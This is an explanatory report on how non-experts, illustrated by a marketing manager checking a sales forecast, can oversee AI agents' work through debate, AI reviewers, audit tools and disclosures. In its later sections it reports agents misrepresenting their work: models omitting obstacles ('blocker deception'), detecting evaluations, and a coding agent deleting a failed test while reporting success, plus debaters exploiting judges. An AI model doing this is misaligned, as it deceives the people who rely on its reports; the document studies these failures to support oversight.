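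Letting AI buyers recognise sellers had no consistent effect. It raised the buyers' total income from $103 to $184 when the sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it from $160 to $55 when the sellers were selfish. The simulations used a game in which cheating is profitable, and the models were instructed to find a strategy, so the results don't show that agents cheat the people they work for. However, they suggest that a buying agent may be no better than its owner at noticing why a price is low.

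### How a novice can choose between experts

Economic rules can make sellers more honest, but the manager may still have to choose between two experts who disagree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether someone who stays a novice can make that choice with good reason. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that the novice could try to settle the disputed question herself or judge how reliable the experts are. Goldman takes the second approach and examines five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

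A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but she can watch how two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers can also be a sign of mastery, but a weak one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. This sign is close to worthless with an AI, because the models produce fluent answers in seconds whether they are right or wrong.

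Agreement among experts is useful only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds no support to his view, however many followers he has.

He proves this with Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the manager thinks her forecast is as likely to be sound as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A reviewer approves 90% of sound forecasts and 30% of unsound ones. When he approves hers, she should multiply the odds by 90/30, which makes them 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the forecast is sound. For a second approval, what matters is this ratio:

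P(second approves | first approved, forecast sound) / P(second approves | first approved, forecast unsound)

If the second reviewer is just as accurate and works independently, the ratio is again 3, and the odds become 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. If he copies the first, both probabilities are 100%, the ratio is 1, and the manager should stay at 75%. The same is true if the second reviewer copies only sometimes, as long as he is equally likely to do so whether or not the forecast is sound.

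In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption, and that agreement between people who aren't independent can sometimes count as evidence. For example, if followers chose their guru carefully, their choice might give a novice some evidence that he is reliable. This defence is hard to apply to AI models, because if two models agree as a result of learning from similar data, neither chose the other for its accuracy.

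Credentials are a form of agreement among experts, because established experts certify new ones. An AI's nearest equivalent is a benchmark score, which is a worse guide than a degree to work outside the test. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on long professional tasks than on questions about workbooks.

Novices can often find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The manager can likewise discount what an AI company says about its own product. Erlei's experiment shows that an AI's instructions are in one way easier to inspect than a person's motives. But training also influences an AI, and training it to win human approval can raise approval without raising accuracy.

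Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can check by looking up. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell when it starts working again. A novice can therefore verify that an expert keeps getting things right without understanding how the expert does it.

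This kind of evidence works for an AI too, if the answers become known and the AI stays the same. Instead of waiting for the quarter to end, the manager could give the agent the first 20 of her 27 weeks of sales, ask it to forecast the other seven, and compare its figures with what happened. She would have to make sure the agent couldn't access the last seven weeks of data, and repeat the test when the model changed. Results from seven ordinary weeks would also be little evidence of how well the agent forecasts Christmas sales. But she could run the test without knowing statistics, and it could expose a forecast that looks impressive but is badly wrong.

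### AI critics and debate

A critic is an AI that looks for flaws in another AI's work and explains them to the person who has to decide. Critics could help most with omissions, which people rarely notice. For example, if a critic points out that an analysis doesn't mention holidays, a reader who would never have thought of them can easily confirm it.

A critic can also raise false or trivial objections, and a novice may not know which ones matter. In Virk and Liu's study, lists of alternatives to the AI's choices seemed to help some marketing professionals and overwhelm others.

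In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed addressing this problem through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI judges. Each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so honest arguments tend to win even when the judge knows less than either debater.

Suppose the manager's 27 weeks of data run from April to early October, and she wants to know whether the agent's forecast for October to December allows for Christmas. One AI argues that it does, because the model includes a seasonal adjustment. The other replies that the data contain no Christmas, so the model can't have learned from them how much sales rise in December. It tells her to look at the first and last dates in the sales column. She can see from those two dates that the second AI is right, without having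 to assess the statistics herself.

Some disputes end in something harder to check. If the second AI had said that the model's errors were correlated from week to week, and the first had denied it, the manager would have had to guess. Debate also won't expose a flaw that both AIs have overlooked.

### How well debate has worked

The early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the judge could not read. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the debaters were made more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues included questions without a hidden text in a study the same year. On those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

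In 2025, *Confirmation bias* reported two studies with human judges who had help from a capable AI. The oversight methods it tested had no overall advantage over simply consulting the model. It also pointed out a weakness in earlier research, which had compared debate with a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. An ordinary AI assistant usually tries to give the right answer, so it is much harder to beat.

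In Engels' simulated debates, judges with more general ability did better, while more general ability did not help debaters win. This is encouraging for a specialist judging a persuasive AI, but less so for someone who knows little about the question.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments in a larger test with people. They chose ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. A judge picked one of two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

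Debate corrected some of the judges' false beliefs but did not make the judges reliable. Accuracy in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement, but guessing would have scored 50%. With a single adviser, who argued for the wrong statement half of the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 people, which is too few to say that 57.6% is clearly better than either guessing or the 48.8% with a single adviser.

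Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than in most of the experiments with spreadsheets and AI answers. People who had read a debate were right in 61% of all their judgments and 75% of those they made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, so a manager who acted only when she was very sure would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Combining several people's votes also helped. When groups voted after a debate, with more weight for confident members, their accuracy was 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate. Talking the question over afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

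Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 had far more knowledge of the topics than the people did, and even after its drop Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the people were after their improvement. The paper's title therefore doesn't mean that people judge better than AI.

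Researchers also use debate to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gave a weak AI judge a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about it, and found that the argument helped the judge score the answer. Carro and colleagues describe two other 2026 results. In one, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, debate training reduced a model's tendency to exploit the way its work is scored.

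### Why a hidden text is easier than a workbook

When a debate is about a text the judge can't see, the debaters can supply the information the judge lacks by quoting the text. For example, if the question is whether a character in a story sold her house, one debater can quote the sentence in which she hands over the keys, and the judge will understand it as well as anyone.

The manager already has the whole workbook but lacks the skill to check it, so a quotation from it helps her much less. If a debater shows her the formula in cell F12, she can confirm that it is there but not that it is wrong. Even a correct formula may depend on dozens of other cells, any of which could contain the real mistake. If the mistake is an omission, the debater has nothing to quote.

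Debate also needs a question with two opposing answers, such as "Did she sell the house?" The manager's question, "Is anything wrong with this forecast?", has hundreds of possible answers, and someone has to choose which one to debate. Debate should therefore suit her best when a critic has already found a specific problem and the dispute depends on a detail she can see or knows from her job, such as a date, a price or a missing product. Software that displays an agent's steps might help her find that detail.

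### A second AI as reviewer

Asking another AI to review the work is much simpler than setting up a debate. An AI reviewer can read every formula in a large workbook in minutes without getting bored. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, but its task was narrow. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge had to assess whole projects, and it was more lenient with bad work than people were.

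An AI reviewer may also miss the errors that the first AI made. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The range for people comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

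Correlated errors can still greatly reduce what a second or third opinion adds. If k forecasts have errors of the same typical size and a pairwise correlation of r, averaging them is as good as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, while three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2, so the second and third models add very little.

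Better models may not solve the problem of AI reviewers sharing an agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often between models that were individually accurate, and between models that shared a developer or an underlying design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As an agent's errors become rarer and harder for people to spot, an AI reviewer may become more likely to share the errors that remain.

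Adding more copies of the same reviewer doesn't help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a question after a debate, with some judges instructed to start with a false belief. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge who alone was right gave in to the others 26% of the time, while a judge who alone was wrong changed its mind 18% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58% to 64%, but did not improve the accuracy of panels of seven copies.

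The manager would therefore do better with a reviewer from a different developer. She could also withhold from the reviewer the first agent's explanation, which might lead it to the same conclusion. Goldman's account suggests also having the reviewer make its own forecast from the original data. If one agent predicts 20% more sales than the other, she knows without reading a formula that at least one forecast is substantially wrong. Agreement would be less informative, because both agents would be using the same 27 weeks of sales, and neither could learn from them what happens at Christmas.

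## Trials of agent designs that make work easier to check

Designers can change how an agent works or presents its results, rather than add a second AI, so that the marketing manager needs less time or skill to find a mistake. Researchers have tested several such designs. People mostly liked them, and some designs helped people understand the work, but there was little sign that people caught more errors.

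### When checking is worth the effort

Someone who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have decided that checking was too much trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, often without realising it.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for the manager. Suppose a bad forecast would cost her company $5,000, her agent gets 20% of forecasts wrong, and she catches 17% of the bad ones. Checking then saves an average of 0.20 × 0.17 × $5,000, or $170. If a check takes three hours and her time costs $60 an hour, she loses money by doing it. In general, checking pays when

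c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the work is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the mistake, and L is the loss if it doesn't. If the manager could catch 57% of bad forecasts, the same three hours would save $570. If the agent improved until only 5% of its forecasts were wrong, her original check would save just $42.50. A design can make checking more worthwhile by lowering c or raising d.

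On this account, an explanation stops people accepting wrong answers only if it makes checking easier. Explanations didn't help in many earlier experiments, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest this was because checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, if an AI estimates the calories in a photographed meal and lists the calories in each ingredient, checking the list is about as much work as estimating the total from scratch.

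Five studies with 731 people tested the idea using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could see the mistake.

In the first study, people shown the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers on large mazes (50 by 50 squares). The route made no difference on small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. In later studies, explanations that were easier to check helped more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right, which supports the idea that some people skip checks because they lose little by being wrong.

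Mazes are unusually well suited to explanations because anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. Even if an agent highlighted every formula behind the manager's forecast, she still wouldn't know which one was wrong. For some checks, she would have to learn statistics first.

### Splitting a formula into parts

Gordon and colleagues use the term "co-audit tool" for software that helps a person double-check an AI's output. One experimental search tool, for instance, coloured the measurements in an AI's answer by the model's confidence in them, and people using it spotted incorrect information faster.

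Another tool translates an AI's code back into plain instructions. If a manager with 27 weeks of sales figures asks for average monthly sales, the AI might write code that divides the sales column by 12. The tool would then display "Column sales divided by 12". The manager could see the problem without reading any code, because she knows her figures don't cover 12 months.

ColDeco, a research tool from Microsoft, does something similar for complicated spreadsheet calculations. It splits a calculation into helper columns, each with an intermediate result and a description in ordinary language. In Gordon and colleagues' example, an AI has written a program to produce people's initials from their first, middle and last names. The table shows how the result might look for three invented people.

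| First | Middle | Last | Helper column: first two initials | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | May | Cole | AM | AMC |
| Ben | Lee | Hart | BL | BLH |
| Cara | | Diaz | Missing | Missing |

The last column shows that something went wrong for Cara. The helper column shows that this happened before the program reached her surname, and the blank cell beside it suggests why.

In a list of 5,000 people, a user would be unlikely to scroll down to Cara's row, so ColDeco also groups rows by how the program handled them. Here it would put rows with initials in one group and rows with a missing value in another, and the user could look at an example from each. This makes checking much less work and requires no knowledge of code.

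Grouping helps most when a program fails on only some rows. If it made the same mistake on every row, all the rows would fall into one group and none would stand out. For example, a forecast that ignores holidays may treat every week alike, so the holiday weeks it gets wrong would look like all the others.

In *ColDeco*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) asked 24 people to verify AI-written programs using the ColDeco tool. Participants found its features useful, but that doesn't show how often they caught errors. The trial is also dated, because the tool relied on Codex, an early OpenAI model, to write calculations for single spreadsheet columns, and an agent can now build the whole workbook.

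Gordon and colleagues warn that people may rely too much on co-audit tools, especially if they don't understand what the tools can detect. They also advise against letting a model audit itself. A lawyer used ChatGPT to write a legal motion, then asked it whether the cases cited in the motion were real. Its answer was yes, which was wrong, and a judge fined him after he submitted the motion.

### An agent that pauses at each step

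*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent that works inside Excel and divides its whole job into steps. It first lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps.

At each pause, the user sees what the agent did and why, along with the formula and the cells it used. If one formula fills 500 cells, she sees the formula once instead of 500 highlighted cells. She can ask a question or correct only that step. If her correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version so she can compare the two.

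Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts, all of whom had used Excel before, tried PISTA. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts, such as looking up prices on another sheet or removing duplicates.

| Average result | PISTA | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed successfully | 0.53 | 0.50 |
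| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per request to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of any improvement. The difference in success is two or three parts out of 80. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of issues found. Their averages correspond to 34 issues across all the sessions with PISTA and 28 with the plain version. If issues turned up independently, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time. The count also includes issues that the software pointed out, so it doesn't measure what people noticed for themselves.

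The improvement in participants' explanations is statistically significant. After each task, they described what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted points such as naming a formula or giving the reason for a change. But PISTA had just shown participants descriptions of its formulas, so they had more to repeat.

Participants also trusted PISTA more, and one said that as a result they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The results gave little basis for this extra trust, because people completed only about half of each task successfully with either version.

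Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in an agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better ways of reviewing finished work are not enough. They also write that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. Several participants said this about discrepancies flagged in PISTA's opening list, but people can't know what they would have noticed in a finished workbook, and the counts hardly differ. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that an agent's pauses help people follow what it is doing and correct it in fewer words.

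Even that may depend on the user. All 16 participants knew Excel, but only six used the feature that displays formulas. A manager who can't read formulas would gain less from seeing them and would have to rely on the agent's own account of each step.

### Agreeing on a plan first

A user can also give input before the agent changes the workbook. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a "Plan Mode" for a Microsoft spreadsheet agent. The agent asks questions about anything unclear, then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can change the plan or tell the agent to carry out only part of it.

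The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly, and the researchers excluded anyone unfamiliar with formulas. Half of them built a household budget and a personal schedule, while the other half chose a holiday and a film from large data tables. Everyone used Plan Mode for one task and an ordinary agent for the other.

Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, which led them to explain what they wanted earlier. With Plan Mode, they gave 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the workbook, compared with 41% with the ordinary agent. They preferred Plan Mode on almost every survey question about creativity and collaboration, though it took them longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8).

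The finished workbooks contained similar features, and nearly everyone was satisfied with the results of both methods. But Kumar and colleagues compared only what the workbooks contained, such as expense categories and charts, and did not count errors. A personal schedule or a choice of film has no answer key, so the trial can't show whether planning prevents mistakes.

People also made little use of their control over the plan. Only ten of the 24 changed the first plan at all, and only two edited its steps directly, although 14 praised the ability to do so. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the agent's questions to decide what mattered. Those questions help if they cover the right things. The manager could answer "Do these 27 weeks include Christmas?" in seconds, and her answer could prevent a serious omission. If the agent doesn't ask, she may approve a sensible-looking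 seven-step plan with that omission.

Microsoft has since added Plan Mode to Excel Copilot, its AI assistant for spreadsheets. The researchers work for Microsoft and acknowledge that this could have influenced how they interpreted the results.

### Showing a record of what the agent did

Many agents leave a record of their actions, such as the web pages they opened and the reasons they gave for each step. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how well people can use such records to find errors. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that searches the web and fills in forms. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

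In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and watched it work. One task was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated the price. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive.

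The second study tried three shorter summaries of finished work. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text with links to screenshots. The third listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements of the task, with a tick beside each requirement it had met. Participants had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time |
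|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because people often accepted a wrong answer when the agent's approach seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page.

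In the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the evidence for it. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
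| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are derived from the published averages. People caught as many wrong answers with the ordinary record as with the new display. Overall accuracy was higher with the new display only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

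People seemed to find errors faster with the new display, but there were so few participants that the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that confidence rose among people who missed an error is slightly stronger, but also uncertain. With the new display, people were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they correctly rejected one.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own record, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A tick makes checking feel easier, but one that repeats the agent's mistake doesn't help people find it.

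The list of assumptions is more promising for someone who can't follow an agent's methods. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay less, and only two of the 12 participants noticed. Anyone could have corrected that assumption if the agent had stated it clearly. Likewise, the manager could object if the agent listed "Assumes that December sales follow the same pattern as summer sales". But the list will omit any assumption that the agent doesn't identify.

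These results fit those of Virk and Liu, in whose study clearer steps seemed to help marketing professionals notice only the simplest flaw. They also suggest that designers shouldn't choose displays by how much people like them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with designs that force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. With these designs, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions but also fewer of its right ones. They did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

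### Asking the user to confirm examples

In *What You See Is What You Test*, people ticked the values they believed were right. An agent could make such checking easier by choosing a few revealing cases and asking the user what should happen in each.

Suppose the manager wants a program that pays a $500 bonus to anyone who sells at least 50 televisions in a month, "not counting returns". The agent could interpret this in at least three ways. Program A ignores returns. Program B subtracts televisions that customers return in the same month. Program C subtracts any television sold that month that a customer later returns. The agent looks for cases in which the programs give different results.

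| Case | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 52 in March; customers return 3 of them in March | $500 | $0 | $0 |
| Sells 52 in March; customers return 3 of them in April | $500 | $500 | $0 |

If the manager answers "$0" to the first case, the agent can discard program A. If she answers "$0" to the second, only program C is left. She has then chosen among three programs without reading any of them, using only her knowledge of the company's bonus policy. The agent can also keep her answers as tests and rerun them whenever it changes the program.

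In Zhong and colleagues' study, non-programmers using a method like this did as well as database experts. Kaufman and Murali mention TiCoder, a similar tool that uses tests to work out what a software developer wants.

An agent that uses this method should probably ask for the user's answer before showing its own, because people are more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. The method also has two limits that better questions can't remove. If all the programs share a mistake, they never disagree about it, so the agent has no reason to ask. The user also has to know the right answer, so the manager can answer a question about who should get a bonus but not one about how many televisions will sell in December.

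### Asking the user to approve assertions

An assertion must hold for every input the program might receive, so it checks more than an example does but is harder for a person to judge. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, even programmers correctly judged only 49% of the wrong assertions, compared with 74% of the right ones. They were shown short Python functions with assertions from an older OpenAI model.

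Suppose an AI writes 100 assertions and ten are wrong. Programmers with these success rates would approve about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and reject the other 23. They would also approve five of the wrong ones, so 7% of the assertions they approved would be wrong, compared with 10% of the original 100.

One function in the experiment returns the items that appear in both of two lists, with each item listed once. The wrong assertion for it looks plausible but fails when the first list contains a repeated item. If Ana appears twice on a company's first list of customers and once on its second, the function should list her once, but the assertion requires it to list her twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the right one accepted it.

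Programmers also spent longer, on average, on wrong assertions they correctly rejected (123 seconds) than on those they mistakenly accepted (97 seconds).

The plain-English explanations that came with some assertions did not significantly improve people's judgements, even when the explanations were accurate. People whose explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had no explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also significantly more confident. An incomplete explanation may make an assertion seem simpler than it is.

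Programming experience did not predict who judged the assertions well, but in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, more skilled programmers fixed more defects. The difference may be because programmers in that study could run the code and try their own examples. In a follow-up, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud. Participants often did better when they could match each part of an assertion to a part of the function's description. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in seven of 12 cases.

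All the participants were programmers, but the results give little reason to think non-programmers would do better. Non-programmers couldn't read the assertion, so they would have to depend on the plain-English explanation, which did not help the programmers. They also couldn't tell when the explanation left something out. Their approval of an agent's assertions may therefore not be a meaningful check.

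The agent could instead turn the assertion into a question about a particular case. Almost anyone could say whether Ana should appear once or twice on a list of shared customers. Thinking to ask about a repeated name is harder, but software can search for cases like that.

Assertions can still help people who can't program if the assertions are about something those people know. In the earlier spreadsheet experiments, people could set sensible limits on the hours an employee worked. The manager can say that more televisions should sell in the week before Christmas than in an ordinary week in September, even though she can't say how many. If the agent asked her for a few expectations like this before it started, the computer could check the forecast against them, and a forecast that ignored Christmas would probably fail.

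## Disclosures, safe defaults and limits on what agents may do

All of those designs require the marketing manager to examine something, even if only one name on a customer list. Other remedies require less of her. An agent can tell her where its work is weak, software can limit the damage from a mistake, and the law can determine who pays for it. In the table, "in use" means that some products or companies already apply the remedy, but the evidence for it comes from reasoning and incidents rather than trials.

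| Remedy | How it could help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Makes people more careful | Tested, with mixed results |
| Error rate for this kind of task | Shows how risky the work is | Tested, and can raise or lower trust |
| Confidence for each item | Points to the doubtful parts | Tested, with mixed results |
| List of assumptions | Lets people correct a wrong one | Tested in small trials |
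| Statement of what the agent did not do | Makes omissions visible | Proposed |
| Private unless published | Keeps strangers out of a faulty app | In use |
| Undo and backups | Reverses the damage | In use |
| Test copy before live data | Keeps accidents away from real records | In use |
| Approval only for irreversible steps | Saves attention for what matters | In use |
| Referral to a human expert | Gives the check to someone who can do it | Tested in medical imaging, proposed for agents |
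| Supplier liability | Gives the maker a reason to prevent errors | Tested in laboratory markets |

### Warnings and error rates

Chatbot makers already warn people that their systems can make mistakes, as Mitchell and colleagues note. But the same warning comes with every answer, so it gives the manager no reason to check this forecast more carefully than the last one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists trials of several kinds of disclosure. In one, Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic questions and estimation problems, first without help and then with an AI's advice. Some of the advice came with a disclaimer, and some had its uncertain parts highlighted. These measures made people accept wrong advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling wrong advice from right.

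Being more suspicious of everything does not help much. Suppose 20 of the manager's 100 workbooks are wrong, and a warning leads her to reject 30 at random. On average, she rejects 6 wrong workbooks and 24 correct ones, and 20% of those she accepts are still wrong.

An error rate for the task is more specific. Giving students an error rate lowered their confidence in Panko's research, though it was less clear that it reduced their errors. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied more on a system after receiving information about its accuracy. The rate also has to come from similar work. Agents do much better on single spreadsheet instructions than on whole workflows, and a supplier would rather advertise the rate for single instructions.

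People may also give more weight to what they have seen than to what a supplier tells them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people thought it was right, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. This is a problem when mistakes go unnoticed, because the model will seem more accurate to the manager than it is.

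Describing where a system fails may help more than giving its overall failure rate. In 2023, Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested such descriptions with 225 people, who used an AI to spot fake reviews and to classify satellite images and birds. The descriptions could improve people's accuracy, partly by helping them notice the AI's failures. These people could see the reviews and pictures themselves. The manager could make similar use of a note that her agent often ignores holidays when it has less than a year of data, because she knows when the holidays are.

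### Confidence for each item

An agent could also show a confidence level for each figure or statement. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research on older AI systems in which showing confidence as a percentage improved people's performance and helped them trust the system to the right degree. Results with language models are more mixed.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three displays in a large experiment. One showed uncertainty word by word, another for each relationship between facts in the answer, and the third as a single rating for the whole answer. The word-by-word display made people agree with the AI more often overall and did not lower their confidence in their own final answers. Perhaps a few highlighted words made the rest of the text look reliable.

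The other two displays did lower people's confidence. But people who saw uncertainty for each relationship clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying more on the AI. They seem to have treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking other sources.

People's confidence can also follow the AI's certainty more closely than its accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, who saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The explanations did not affect people's confidence in their decisions. When the AI's advice was wrong, the groups' average confidence was between 5.6 and 5.8 out of 7, only slightly lower than when the advice was right. The AI's certainty had a larger but still modest effect on confidence.

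How an AI words its uncertainty also matters. Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions in 2024, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more answers right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* describes another study, in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate.

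The same paper describes one reason confidence scores may not improve decisions. In an earlier experiment, people accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations than its low-confidence ones, as they should. But the low-confidence cases were difficult for people too, so knowing which cases were doubtful did not help them get those cases right.

The manager would have the same problem. Suppose her agent forecasts sales of 100 products and gets ten wrong. It marks 20 forecasts as doubtful, including seven of the wrong ones. If she can't judge those 20, she only learns which ones to worry about. If she can send them to a statistician, he has only a fifth of the forecasts to check and could correct up to seven of the ten errors. The other three errors are among the 80 unmarked forecasts, which she now has more reason to trust.

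### What the agent assumed or left out

A manager can correct an agent's assumptions if the agent lists them. Wang and colleagues argue that agents should state their assumptions and signal uncertainty as they work. Otherwise, people reject a result, explain what they wanted and then discover a new misunderstanding. Lists of assumptions had mixed results in the trials of Magentic-UI.

A statement of gaps would list what the agent did not do, could not do or did not test, so that people can notice these omissions. One line might be "This forecast does not allow for Christmas".

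Such a statement could also help people notice a defect they would otherwise miss. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people readily noticed an agent's faulty code when an automatic check failed, but often missed defects that passed it. In interviews before that experiment, one person said that discovering an AI had cited an article that did not exist "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things. A clear admission at the top of a report might have the same effect before any harm is done, though the experiment did not test this.

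But like a list of assumptions, the statement can cover only the gaps the agent recognises, and agents do not always report those gaps honestly.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A supplier can therefore get an agent to disclose more of these obstacles without retraining the model, but users of the same model in another product may not get those instructions.

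The tests may also make the models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

Records of real use show a similar problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and noted this in its reasoning, but its summary for the user listed the tests as converted, with a green tick. The sessions were all about programming, so the rate for office work could be different.

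Mitchell and colleagues propose two ways to test an agent's reports. Software or an auditor can compare the agent's summary with the log of what it did, which would have exposed the deleted test. People can also give the agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a file they have deleted, to see whether it reports the problem. The manager could do this by asking for a forecast that uses a returns file she has removed. If the agent delivers the forecast without mentioning the missing file, she should not rely on its other statements about gaps. If it does mention the file, that is weaker evidence that its other statements are reliable, because it may still leave out something less obvious.

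### Limiting the damage

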